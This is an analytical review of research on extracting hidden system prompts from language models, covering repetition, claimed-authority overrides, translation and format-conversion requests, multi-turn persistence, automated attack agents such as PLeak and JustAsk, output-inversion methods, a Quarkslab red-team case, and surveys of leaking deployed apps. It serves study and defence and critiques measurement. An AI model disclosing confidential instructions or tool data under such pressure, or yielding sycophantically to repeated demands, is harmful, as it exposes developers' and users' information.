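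A separate test on simulated versions of the assistants used prompts from a public collection of leaks as the reference. Replies to explicit requests for the prompt had an average embedding similarity to the reference of roughly 0.46 to 0.69, but many of them were refusals or paraphrased fragments. A programming assistant's refusal can easily share a subject and some vocabulary with its instructions, so a middling similarity score is poor evidence that anything leaked.

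### Repetition, authority and translation

Researchers have sorted single requests into as few as two types and as many as 14. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit requests, which name the hidden instructions, from implicit ones, which set a task that the model can complete only by quoting those instructions. Most published requests rely on repetition, claimed authority, translation or a change of format, and many combine two or more.

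Requests for plain repetition ask the model to restate earlier text, sometimes by completing a template in which the prompt is the missing piece. Zhang and colleagues based their attack on such requests. When Xie and colleagues tried explicit versions on commercial programming assistants running 2025 models, they usually recovered nothing. One exception was the assistant Cline running on Grok 4, where a bare request recovered 62% of the pooled sentences. Because these requests are easy to recognise, developers can easily write refusals to them and add those to a model's training, as OpenAI did for its instruction hierarchy. This probably accounts for much of the decline in their success.

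In an override, the sender claims more authority than the developer, for example by declaring the earlier instructions void or announcing a special mode in which the usual rules do not apply. The model cannot check such a claim, but overrides do not reliably help. In the simulated assistants, adding one to a plain request raised the similarity score very slightly for three and lowered it for the other three. Overrides also failed in most cases on the real products, but with GitHub's Copilot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro they recovered 87% of the pooled sentences, far more than any other method.

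Translation became a prominent way to extract prompts because it worked on Bing Chat. Zhang and colleagues asked the assistant for its rules and got them when they requested the reply in Japanese, but not in English. One possible explanation is that the model itself was more likely to disclose its prompt in another language, as mismatched generalization would predict. Zhang and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that Microsoft's software checked finished replies for the prompt's English wording and so missed the translation.

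Jawad and Brunel's results fit the simpler explanation. They tested three models on two collections of prompts, sending the same 59 requests with and without an instruction to reply in a particular language. No filter checked the replies. By the paraphrase test, the language instruction increased leakage in one of the six comparisons, from 22% to 25%, and left it unchanged or reduced it in the other five. The models seem to have been no more likely to disclose a prompt when told to reply in Portuguese or French. Translation may still help an attacker get a reply past software that looks for exact wording.

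### Asking for another format

A request can also present disclosure as a conversion task, asking the model to rewrite its instructions as structured data, a log file or a code. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested this kind of request in isolation in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*. They wrote 80 system prompts containing confidential details and kept the 46 that every model protected when asked directly. They then asked seven models for those prompts in various formats, changing only the name of the format.

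The requested format strongly affected how often models disclosed their prompts. GPT-4.1-mini disclosed something from 44 of the 46 prompts when the request named a common configuration-file format, and from three when it named Morse code. Across the seven models, requests for that configuration format succeeded between 50% and 96% of the time, and requests for Morse code between 0% and 20%. Small changes in wording also affected the results, even when the meaning stayed the same. Sahu and colleagues think that the models treat a request for structured output as a legitimate formatting task. Difficult codes probably also fail because models have trouble writing them accurately. Sahu and colleagues checked beforehand that each model could produce a format, but encoding a whole prompt is harder than completing a short trial.

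These rates somewhat exaggerate the effect of format. The direct questions asked for the confidential details, while the format requests asked for the system prompt. The language model that judged the replies also counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak. The differences between formats are still informative, because all the format requests asked for the same thing and the same model judged the replies. A developer who tested only direct questions would not have seen these differences.

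Requests for a particular output format can expose much more than the system prompt. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), published by the security company Quarkslab on 26 November 2026, describes more than 200 attempts on a customer-support assistant that a Quarkslab client had not yet released. The first 129 asked the assistant to disclose something about itself, and all failed. They included disguised requests, claims about the sender's role, fake debugging records and questions hidden inside legitimate ones.

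The testers then stopped asking about the assistant and began specifying how it should present its answers. Their first attempt at this failed, but the next, attempt 131, drew out some information. Over the rest of the exercise, requests for structured output led the assistant to disclose its tool calls and their inputs, the documents it had retrieved, and the results of a classifier that screened messages for safety. Some of the documents were internal procedures for support staff. The testers also learned how the system divided its work among several agents. The system prompt never leaked, so a test that scored only system prompt leaks would have missed all of these disclosures.

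El Yadini blames the placement of the safeguard as a rule in the system prompt. The rule led the assistant to refuse questions about itself but did not check what its answers contained. A customer's question about an insurance claim is legitimate, and a preference for structured data over prose seems legitimate too.

Replies vary from one attempt to the next, so the testers repeated promising requests in fresh sessions until they worked reliably. To protect the client, El Yadini demonstrates the leak on a replica, a GPT-4.1-mini support assistant for a fictional health insurer. It answers an ordinary question about a claim in prose, but returns the tool's raw output when the user asks the same question and requests structured data. The replica's tools and documents are known in advance, so there is no doubt that the disclosed material is real. It is simpler than the client's system, whose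 underlying model Quarkslab never identified. El Yadini uses the replica to show how the leak works, not to measure how often such requests succeed.

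## Conversations and automated agents that search for a working request

Zhang and colleagues sent a model 105 requests for its prompt, each in a new conversation, so a refusal had no effect on the next attempt. When a second request is made in the same conversation, the model's context also contains the first request and the reply to it, which can change the outcome.

### Asking again in the same conversation

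In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (2024), Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues at Salesforce measured how much a second turn increases leakage. They built a question-answering assistant whose context held task instructions and two retrieved documents, and wrote 200 questions each on news, finance, law and medicine. In the first turn, the attacker asked one of these questions and requested the hidden text. In the second, the attacker claimed that the model had forgotten to follow that request, and repeated it. They counted a reply as a leak if it reproduced about 90% of either the instructions or the documents.

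The average success rate across ten models rose from 17.7% in the first turn to 86.2% in the second. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%, while Gemini Pro's rose only from 28.7% to 43.2%. The tests took place in March 2024 and newer models have replaced all ten, so the study's comparisons are now more useful than its rates. Agarwal and colleagues also varied the two turns in a smaller experiment.

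| First turn | Second turn | Leaks in second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Challenge only | 21.0% |
| Question only | Challenge and request | 57.5% |
| Question and request | Request repeated | 47.2% |
| Question and request | Challenge and request repeated | 86.5% |

A single request succeeded about 17% of the time in these runs. Repeating it worked far better, and adding the challenge nearly doubled that higher rate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to the user. GPT-4's results fit that explanation well, since it leaked in 22.5% of cases when the attacker only repeated the request and in every case when the attacker also challenged it. The challenge slightly lowered Claude 2.1's rate, from 78% to 71%, which does not fit the explanation.

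Persistence may not account for the whole increase. The first request accompanied an ordinary question, and models that didn't leak often just answered that question. The second-turn message contained nothing else to answer. When the attacker made no request until the second turn, the request still succeeded 57.5% of the time. Some of the increase therefore probably comes from the second message's wording and from the absence of another question in it.

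A measurement error, by contrast, probably made the increase in leakage from the first turn to the second look somewhat smaller than it was. Agarwal and colleagues checked their leak detector against 200 replies that they had labelled by hand. It missed no leaks, but only 64% of the first-turn replies it flagged were real leaks, compared with 96% in the second turn. A detector with these errors overestimates leakage, though they conclude that theirs probably underestimates it. The true first-turn rate was probably nearer 11%.

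An attacker can also spread a request over several messages that each look harmless, as Nayan and colleagues point out. A customer might ask Acme's support agent what guidelines it follows on refunds, and later ask it to be more precise about the wording. Both questions are reasonable, so software that judges each message separately is unlikely to block either. The attacker can also change approach after a refusal, and can piece the prompt together from replies that each disclose a small part.

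### What automated methods optimize

People can do all this by hand, but it is slow. Researchers have automated it in several ways, which differ in what they optimize and how much access they need to a model's internals.

Sending a fixed list of requests requires no optimization and only black-box access. For *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote 42 requests, three in each of 14 categories, and combined some of the categories into ten compound requests. They tested the requests on seven models with 197 system prompts from GPTs, the custom chatbots that people build on OpenAI's platform. They counted a request as successful if the reply contained more than 80% of the system prompt.

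With no defence, every model had at least one request that succeeded on more than 80% of the prompts. Results varied much more between categories. The best single request extracted 99% of the prompts from GPT-4, but the best requests from each category averaged 54%. Compound requests raised this average to 66% for GPT-4 and lowered it from 70% to 46% for Llama-2-70b-chat. Wang and colleagues had chosen which categories to combine by how well they worked on GPT-4, so it isn't surprising that the compound requests suited GPT-4 best. A catalogue is good for comparing models because everyone can send the same requests, but a model's maker can also train against it.

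PLeak, which Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, describe as the first automated prompt leaking attack, tunes the wording of a query mathematically. This requires the weights of a model, which the attacker doesn't have for a commercial product. PLeak therefore tunes its queries on an open substitute model with a set D of substitute prompts, and then sends them to the real target. It looks for the query a that minimizes this loss:

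L(a) = − Σ_p (1/n_p) Σ_i log Pr(p_i | p, a, p_1, …, p_{i−1})

The outer sum runs over the prompts p in D, and n_p is the number of tokens in p. Each probability is the chance that the substitute model writes the next token of the prompt correctly, given the prompt, the query and all the correct earlier tokens. The loss is low when the model is nearly certain to recite the whole prompt.

Each token must be nearly certain because small chances of error accumulate. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it recites a 200-token prompt perfectly only 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 82% of the time. Hui and colleagues made the search easier by first tuning queries to extract only the first few tokens of each prompt, then gradually lengthening the target. The opening tokens matter most because a model that has started reciting a text correctly is likely to continue.

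PLeak recovered the exact system prompt from 68% of 50 applications on the chatbot platform Poe, compared with 20% for handwritten queries from earlier studies and 18% for methods adapted from jailbreaking. These results show that a query tuned on one model can work on others. However, PLeak depends on that transfer, and its loss function does not require the query to read like something a customer would write.

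LeakAgent, first called PrivAgent, trains a language model to write the requests. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts are scored and it becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The method needs no access to the target's weights, but someone has to score the attempts, which is easiest when the prompts are already known. According to *Just Ask*, the training used only 87 prompts and did not account for defences.

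### JustAsk

*Just Ask* makes the strongest claims for automation. Xiang Zheng and colleagues released the paper in January 2026, revised it in June and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their agent, JustAsk, is a language model that can write and run code. It needs no training or access to weights. It chooses one of 28 fixed strategies, writes a message to suit that strategy and records whether it worked.

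Fourteen of the strategies fit in a single message. They include role play, translation, claims of authority and introspection (inviting the model to reflect on itself). The other fourteen span several turns, for example by starting with a small request and working up to a large one. The researchers also sort the strategies by the two failures of safety training proposed in *Jailbroken*. Unusual formats and framings are meant to exploit mismatched generalization, and persuasion is meant to exploit competing objectives.

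A ten-turn conversation could combine these strategies in about four trillion ways, so the agent can't try them all. It chooses with an upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard method for deciding when to repeat what has worked and when to try something else. Each strategy s gets a score:

UCB(s) = r_s + √2 × √(ln N / n_s)

Here n_s is the number of attempts with strategy s, r_s is the share of those attempts that succeeded, and N is the number of attempts with all strategies. The agent uses the strategy with the highest score. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the agent uses a strategy more often.

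Suppose the agent has used role play eight times, with six successes, and translation twice, with one success. Role play scores 0.75 + 0.76 = 1.51 and translation scores 0.50 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the agent tries translation next, despite its worse record. If translation fails twice more, its score drops to 0.25 + 1.11 = 1.36. Role play now scores 0.75 + 0.79 = 1.54, so the agent goes back to it.

This rule may have contributed little. Its formula divides by n_s, so it is undefined for an untried strategy, and the usual convention is to try every option once before comparing scores. JustAsk had 28 strategies but only 20 attempts per model, and it stopped at the first success, so it could not have tried every strategy on a single model. Under that convention, the rule could have guided the choice of strategy only if the agent carried its records over from one model to the next.

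### Forty-one models, Claude Code and five production assistants

The researchers ran JustAsk on 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Twelve were closed models, 23 were open and six were open models that others had fine-tuned. By the researchers' criterion, the agent succeeded on all 41. It needed only a single introspective request for 33 of them and longer conversations for the other eight, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

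JustAsk grew out of an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which hands some jobs to subagents with their own prompts. When the researchers asked Claude Code for its prompt and those of its subagents, it disclosed its own at once. The subagents refused at first, but Claude Code obtained their prompts after the researchers told it to use an extraction strategy. The introduction to *Just Ask* gives the length of Claude Code's own prompt as 6,973 tokens, but that is the total for five agents. The main agent's prompt is 1,707 tokens.

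The recovered text included practical rules, such as limiting the subagent that explores a user's files to reading them and giving another detailed instructions for avoiding destructive commands. The text also showed how Claude Code divides its work, which an attacker might find more useful than the wording of any one prompt. But the text was poorly protected from the start, because the software runs on the user's own computer, and other people had already recovered the prompts by reverse-engineering the program.

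The June version also reports a mean similarity of 0.703 for five production assistants. This is close to the 0.719 that JustAsk averaged on four models with undefended prompts written by the researchers. These are embedding similarities, so a score of around 0.7 doesn't show that two texts contain the same rules.

### What 100% success means

In a lay summary for the conference, the researchers write that JustAsk "recovered the hidden instructions nearly every time" (*Just Ask*). For most of the 41 models, however, they had no real prompt to compare with, so they relied on a consistency score. This score is the average of two embedding similarities, one between replies to the same strategy and one between replies to different strategies. They counted an extraction as successful if it scored at least 0.7.

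The success rate depends heavily on that threshold, falling from 100% at 0.70 to 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% (19 of the 41 models) at 0.85. The researchers chose 0.70 by comparing the score distributions of successful and failed attempts, but without the real prompts it is hard to know which attempts had succeeded.

A stricter threshold would not solve the main problem, which is that a model can invent similar system prompts in reply to different requests. *Just Ask* gives an example in which two strategies make an unnamed model give replies with a similarity of 0.891, enough to pass even a threshold of 0.85. In both replies, the model names its developer, describes itself as helpful, safe and honest, and says that it refuses harmful or illegal requests. Nearly any commercial assistant could give that description even without a system prompt, because it is trained to behave that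 way.

The researchers' grading suggests that many of the extractions were of this kind. They judged one of the 41 (2%), Grok's, to be verbatim. Twelve (29%) had detailed structure and specific rules, and the other 28 (68%) contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest. The January version also states that 91% of the extractions contained explicit statements about which instructions take priority, which is hard to reconcile with two-thirds of them being generic.

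Some of the models may have had no hidden prompt. A model reached through a bare interface, rather than a company's product, may have no instructions in its context, although a provider can add some. If there were none, the model could only have described its training or made something up. Anyone can test this case with the 23 open models by running one with an empty system prompt, applying the same strategies and seeing what consistency score it gets.

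The wrong names that some models gave for their makers also suggest that those models were drawing on their training and not on hidden text, because a real system prompt would often have stated the model's name and developer. Eleven of the 41 models claimed at least once to come from a company other than the one that built them, most often OpenAI, and six of the eleven never gave the right answer. The researchers blame training data that contain text written by other companies' models, which seems right.

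Models can also reproduce another product's prompt that they learned in training. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report on the project page for *System Prompt Open* that Qwen-2.5 sometimes began its replies with the known opening of GPT-4's system prompt before correcting itself. A model that did this reliably would get a high consistency score for text its developer never wrote.

### Checks against known prompts

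The researchers had the real text to compare with in a few cases. xAI has published Grok's system prompt, and the version JustAsk extracted had a similarity of 0.89 to it. The extracted version also reproduced the prompt's markup and details about a subscription. Grok might have learned some of the public prompt in training, but the simplest explanation is that it copied the text from its context.

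JustAsk's version of one Claude Code subagent's prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to the text that other people had recovered from the program. In March 2026, a packaging error exposed Claude Code's source. *System Prompt Open* compares the researchers' January extractions with that source and reports 85% to 95% accuracy. However, one extraction omitted two sections and about 40% of the detailed points on code style, and another added explanations that were not in the source. The extractions were clearly real, but nobody could have told from the extracted text alone which parts were missing or made up.

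In the broadest check, the researchers themselves planted the prompts in four models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. As the conversations went on, the replies became more consistent and more similar to the planted prompts, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two measures. With Opus, for instance, consistency rose from 0.42 after two turns to 0.88 after eight, and similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.87.

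This correlation is the best support in *Just Ask* for the consistency score, but it is weaker than it looks. Opus had a consistency of 0.70 after five turns and a similarity of 0.58, and Gemini had 0.72 and 0.61. Both would have counted as successes at the threshold, despite only moderate similarity. Every model in this experiment had a prompt to disclose, so the correlation can't show how a model without one would score.

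A more serious problem is that the researchers wrote the planted prompts using identities and guidelines that JustAsk had extracted from the same models earlier. If an earlier extraction from Opus was really Opus's usual description of itself, the planted prompt would contain that description, and Opus could match it closely by ignoring the prompt and describing itself again. The experiment therefore can't distinguish copying the prompt from repeating a usual self-description when the similarity is high.

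Made-up secrets would have avoided this, because a model can't guess a random key. The researchers included some in earlier versions of the test, then removed them because they "proved impractical to extract" and seldom appear in real prompts. This suggests that JustAsk, despite its reported success rate of 100%, is much better at obtaining a description of a model's guidelines than a particular string. The description may be enough for a competitor, but it wouldn't help someone looking for a password.

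### Whether the search helps

An agent that searches for better requests has little to add if plain requests usually work. JustAsk succeeded on its first attempt with about 85% of the models. With three attempts allowed on Claude Sonnet 4, plainly asking for the prompt scored 0.801 and the full method scored 0.756. This comparison covers one model and few attempts, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, a method that learns from experience should at least match plain asking, and this one showed no sign of doing so.

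The search could matter more for models that resist, but the evidence that it succeeds is weakest for those models. Against GPT-5.2-Codex, JustAsk took eleven turns. It presented itself as a researcher, asked about the design of AI systems and about particular kinds of rules, and finally requested a complete template, which the model could treat as a fictional example. The researchers believe that the template mirrors the structure of the real prompt, but they had no official text to compare it with, and a model asked for a plausible template can simply invent one.

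In another of the published conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 denied having any verbatim document to share. The denial may be false, since developers have trained models to deny that they can see a system message when one is present. If it was true, the researchers counted an extraction even though there was nothing to extract.

JustAsk shows that an agent can run the whole process without help, from choosing a strategy to judging the replies. This makes it easier to test many products at once, both for attackers and for developers who want to check their own. JustAsk also compares instructions meant to prevent disclosure.

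### Longer prompts and stricter scores

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, avoided the problem of missing prompts by testing only on prompts they already had. They assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest gave the model a persona in about 100 tokens, and the most complex came from commercial services, some over 4,000 tokens long. An older attack based on direct requests did worse at each level, and also when software removed the model's reasoning and tool calls from the response.

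Zhang and colleagues had found almost no connection between a prompt's length and how much of it leaked, but they used simpler prompts. Li and colleagues' levels differ in more than length. The fourth adds defences, and the fifth uses real prompts instead of ones written by GPT-4o. Their results show that complex prompts are harder to extract, but not which kind of complexity matters.

ExtraHerO starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains and tries to fill it in section by section. After each reply, one language model describes what is still missing, and another uses that description to write the next question. The search stops when replies contain few new words. If new words keep appearing while the questions stay much the same, the program treats this as a sign that the target has begun making up material and starts again with a different approach.

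The target was GPT-4o, an old model by the time the study appeared in November 2026. ExtraHerO's reconstructions averaged 75% on sentence-level similarity to the real prompts. Li and colleagues also listed the important terms in each real prompt, such as names, operations and constraints, and counted how many the reconstruction contained. ExtraHerO recovered 31% of these terms, and the next best method 20%. The gap between the similarity and term-recovery scores matters for JustAsk, whose results rest almost entirely on embedding similarity. The two studies may not have used the same embeddings, so their scores are not interchangeable, but a reconstruction can score about 0.7 on similarity and still miss most of the specific content.

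Scores based on shared words can fail more badly. Li and colleagues compared two instructions, one telling an agent to read a user's calendar and summarize upcoming events, and the other telling it to refuse to do so. ROUGE-L, a close relative of the approximate match, scored their similarity at 84%. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, scored it at 97%.

Like Zhang and colleagues' scores, the count of important terms doesn't penalize invented content. In one example, the real prompt described a warehouse assistant that could check stock, reorder it and predict demand. ExtraHerO recovered all the listed terms and scored 100%, but it also invented responsibilities for quality control, regulatory compliance and supplier reliability. An attacker with only the reconstruction couldn't have told these from the real instructions.

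Developers' own reports don't yet give a clear rate of prompt extraction for current models. By August 2026, OpenAI had added prompt injection results to the system card (an account of a model's safety tests) for GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Direct attacks rarely succeeded, while attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. These results are for prompt injection in general, not prompt extraction.

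## Inferring the prompt from answers to harmless questions

After a few conversations about broken kettles and late parcels, a customer of Acme's support agent may notice that it always opens with sympathy and refers every refund request to in-store staff. Two of the agent's instructions are now easy to guess, though the customer never asked about them and the agent never quoted them. A program can make such guesses more systematically. Researchers use the term "language model inversion" for working out a model's input from its output.

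Inversion has practical advantages over asking for the prompt. The attacker's questions look like any other customer's, so software that screens messages has nothing to flag. Inversion can also work on a product that lets users choose only from a fixed list of questions.

### Traces in the probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* that these probabilities retain a lot of information about earlier text. In 100 passages from Wikipedia, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and looked at how the model's predictions changed later in the passage. The change soon had little effect on the most likely next words, but small differences remained in the probabilities of unlikely ones.

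They then trained a second model, an inverter, to reconstruct the preceding text from a single set of probabilities. With Llama 2 7B as the target, the inverter recovered 27% of short test prompts word for word. It had trouble with names. For example, it reproduced the structure of a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* but replaced the author and title with Salinger and *The Catcher in the Rye*.

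In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities from many consecutive tokens. They recovered 51% of such prompts exactly from the chat version of Llama 2, compared with 23% for the earlier method. System prompts were much harder to recover, and the reconstructions had a word overlap of only 34% to 38% with the originals. Nazir and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages models from revealing system messages. The inverter's unfamiliarity with these prompts probably also contributed, because the overlap rose to between 44% and 51% after they gave it 50 examples from each test collection.

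These methods need a full set of probabilities, which black-box access to commercial services rarely provides. Some services let users make chosen tokens more or less likely, and an attacker can use that to reconstruct the missing probabilities. This takes many queries, and a provider can stop it by removing the feature. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, recovered inputs of up to 17 tokens exactly, but their search also requires the model's weights.

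### Training a model to guess from text

A method called output2prompt infers a prompt from the model's answers alone. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained the method's inverter on pairs of prompts and answers. They knew of no large public collection of system prompts, so they made one by gathering the names and descriptions of 26,000 custom GPTs and having GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each.

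They then gave each of these prompts to GPT-3.5 and asked it to describe itself, suggest things a user might ask, list situations where it would be useful, and compare itself with ChatGPT. They requested 16 short items for each of these four ordinary questions, which made 64 answers per prompt.

The inverter is a version of T5, an older language model, with 222 million parameters. It reads the answers y_1, …, y_64 and learns to write the prompt x that lay behind them. Training adjusts its parameters θ to maximize

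log Pr(x | y_1, …, y_64; θ) = Σ_i log Pr(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, y_1, …, y_64; θ)

where x_i is the i-th token of the prompt. PLeak's loss function has a similar form, but PLeak tunes a query until the target model recites its prompt. With output2prompt, the target only ever answers ordinary questions, and the inverter does the writing. After training on 25,000 prompts, the inverter can take 64 answers from an unfamiliar product and guess the prompt behind them.

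Reading 64 answers at once would normally take a lot of computation, because attention compares every token with every other. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov let each token attend only to tokens in its own answer. For n answers of l tokens each, this cuts the number of comparisons from (nl)² to nl², a 64-fold reduction for 64 answers. The change reduced accuracy only slightly, and training took about four hours on one graphics processor.

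Having several answers helps because any single answer contains details that came from chance and not from the prompt. In an example from *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024), GPT-3.5 inferred a prompt from one answer about ideas for start-ups. Its guess included customer service and data analytics, which appeared in that answer but not in the prompt. Given five answers to the same prompt, it left both topics out. The paper's method, which needs no training, proposes several prompts, runs them, and keeps and revises the ones whose answers most resemble the originals.

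### Accuracy by meaning and by wording

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested output2prompt on three collections of system prompts. They used embeddings to compare the meaning of the real and guessed prompts, and asked GPT-4o whether the two were likely to produce similar outputs. They compared the wording using the overlap of individual words, regardless of order, and BLEU, which counts matching runs of words. All scores in the table are out of 100.

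| System prompts | Embedding similarity | Judged likely to act alike | Word overlap | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, like those in training | 98.1 | 99.0 | 73.8 | 36.8 |
| Real GPTs | 89.9 | 65.5 | 37.6 | 6.4 |
| Role prompts | 83.9 | 77.2 | 28.8 | 2.1 |

The synthetic prompts were an easy test because GPT-3.5 had written them from the same instructions as the training prompts. The test included only 29 real GPT prompts, and the judge accepted the guesses for 19 of them. The judge also compared only the prompts, so its verdicts are predictions about whether the answers would match. These verdicts were sometimes inconsistent with embedding similarity. When the researchers trained the inverter further on 50 role prompts, embedding similarity rose to 92.0, but the judge's acceptance rate fell to 54.5%. They attribute this to noise in the judge's verdicts.

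Exact recovery of a system prompt is very rare. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave output2prompt eight answers for each of 500 synthetic prompts, and it reproduced none of the prompts exactly. Their own method, which uses the target model's weights, reproduced two (0.4%), but GPT-4o rated 94% of that method's guesses a good match in meaning.

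Short user prompts are easier to recover. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, July 2026) describes an inverter that reconstructs the prompt by working backwards from the response, predicting one token at a time. Given a single answer from a small Qwen model, it recovered 65% of prompts exactly, most of them around 25 to 30 tokens long. The rate fell to 17% for answers from a Llama model, which divides text into different tokens. Suhail and colleagues did not test system prompts, and one answer is unlikely to reflect every rule in a long system prompt.

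Inverters are best at recovering a prompt's role and general topic, which affect almost every answer. They are bad at recovering parts that rarely affect an answer. If Acme's prompt had a special rule for recalled kettles, four general questions would probably never trigger it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe an assistant that acts as a historical analyst until the user enters a code word, and then discusses future technology. Without the code word, its answers depend only on the first half of the prompt, so the inverter would recover only that half. Worked examples in a prompt are also hard to recover exactly.

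Guesses at long prompts lose much of the detail. The guesses averaged only 204 tokens when the real prompts averaged 433, but the inverter padded its guesses to an average of 173 tokens when the real prompts averaged 108. BLEU was 36.7 for prompts of the usual length and 14.0 for the longest group. Embedding similarity barely changed, from 97.8 to 97.4, even though guesses in the longest group were less than half as long as the originals, so it cannot show whether a particular rule survived.

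### What an inverter guesses with nothing to go on

An inverter trained on thousands of GPT prompts has learned what such prompts usually look like, so it could score fairly well without learning anything about the particular prompt it is meant to recover. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) measured this effect while testing a defence. It used a 222-million-parameter inverter and followed output2prompt in sampling 64 responses to four ordinary questions. The target models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, tested with 79 real GPT prompts. For a baseline, it removed the system prompt from the target model and still had the inverter try to reconstruct it.

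| Llama 3.1 8B | Embedding similarity | Word overlap | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 83.0 | 22.0 | 1.9 |
| System prompt, no defence | 90.9 | 33.6 | 5.4 |

Most of the similarity of 90.9 therefore does not come from leakage. The real prompt added about 8 points, and the results for Mistral were similar. All three scores rose, so the answers did carry information about the prompt, but far less than a similarity of about 90 suggests.

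The choice of embedding model also affects the score. Li and Klabjan's recovered prompts averaged 90.1% with one of OpenAI's embedding models and 71.2% with another. Nazir and colleagues left the measure out of their results because scores in earlier work were so high that they seemed saturated.

### Leaking what a prompt does

A model that refuses to repeat its prompt still has to follow it, and the effects show in its answers. Jiang and colleagues added an instruction not to disclose the prompt, but it failed in all their tests with ordinary questions. The instruction covers requests for the prompt, not questions about what the assistant can do.

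Jiang and colleagues point out that the only way to guarantee a prompt's privacy is not to give it to the model. An attacker sees samples of LM(p, q), the answers to questions q under the hidden prompt p. If p changes those answers at all, they carry some information about it. But if a different prompt p′ would produce the same answers with the same probabilities, the attacker could not tell p from p′ using the answers alone, however many they collected. Ordinary answers can therefore reveal what a prompt does without determining its exact wording.

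Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, tested how visible a system prompt's effects are in a model's answers. For each of eight sets of tasks, they wrote an original system prompt, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated prompt for a different task in the same field. They ran these on four commercial models and compared the answers within and between models. In 118 of 128 comparisons, the paraphrase's answers were closer to the original's than the unrelated prompt's answers were.

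On average, the choice of prompt accounted for 24.4% of the variation in the answers. The share was 42.9% on maths problems, whose solutions can be set out in many ways, but only 1.7% on a general knowledge test whose questions mostly have one right answer. These figures probably overstate how easy it would be to tell rival products apart, because the unrelated prompts asked for different work. Tone also strongly affected the answers. On one set of tasks with very short answers, Chen and colleagues could distinguish paraphrased copies of a prompt from unrelated prompts almost perfectly, but adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced their accuracy to little better than chance.

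Whether any of this counts as a leak depends on what the developer wanted to hide. Yang and colleagues use "prompt stealing" to mean reconstructing a prompt from a product's behaviour, and "prompt leaking" only for exposing the text itself. They argue that stealing mainly lets someone imitate the product, while leaking can also expose sensitive instructions. The difference hardly matters if a competitor wants to copy Acme's agent, since a prompt that works about as well may be enough.

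Much of what output2prompt recovers is plain from using the product. The synthetic prompts in its main test elaborated on names and descriptions already in a public directory. A general-purpose model that reads the answers can evidently work out most of what output2prompt does. When Ye, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o guess prompts from answers after seeing only four examples, its guesses were acceptable 73% of the time, compared with 79% for output2prompt, although GPT-4o was also the judge.

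It therefore seems reasonable to treat inferring a role, topic or tone as observing the product rather than as a breach. Inversion comes closer to a leak when it combines many answers to reveal a rule that no single customer would notice, such as a preference for one supplier's kettles. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov advise developers not to rely on secret prompts to protect their products from copying, which is sound advice even if their similarity scores are inflated. Harmless questions can reveal more of an agent's document store than of its prompt, because the agent's answers are supposed to pass on what the documents say. But inversion cannot recover a discount code in Acme's prompt if the code never affects an answer, so an attacker would still have to get the model to quote it.

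## How often deployed products leak, and what the leaks are worth

Many of the tests described so far used prompts that researchers chose themselves. Acme would learn little from those tests about its own support agent, because a finished product may also have filters, tools and rules added by its hosting platform. Several groups have therefore sent extraction requests to publicly available products.

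### A survey of 1,200 applications

In a study released in June 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms where people build and share chatbots and agents. The platforms were OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and similar services from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The researchers took extraction requests from public collections and sent each request to an application ten times. They found leaks in 1,064 of the 1,200 applications, or 89%. Rates on individual platforms ranged from 81.0% to 93.5%. The researchers replaced the platforms' names with letters in the results, so readers can't tell which did best.

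The researchers couldn't see the real prompts, so when a developer had left contact details, they asked whether the suspected leak was genuine. For the other applications, text with the same meaning had to appear in at least seven of the ten replies to a request, and two researchers had to read the logs separately and both conclude that the application had leaked.

Yang and colleagues contacted only 368 developers, so most of the 1,064 verdicts probably rest on the consistency check. That check is weaker evidence than the agreement Zhang and colleagues looked for between answers to differently worded requests, because a model may invent the same answer each time it gets the same question. The human readers could reject a vague self-description, but they would have had more trouble spotting a fluent expansion of the application's public listing. The true rate may therefore be somewhat lower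 than 89%, but it would fall below half only if more than 40% of the verdicts were wrong.

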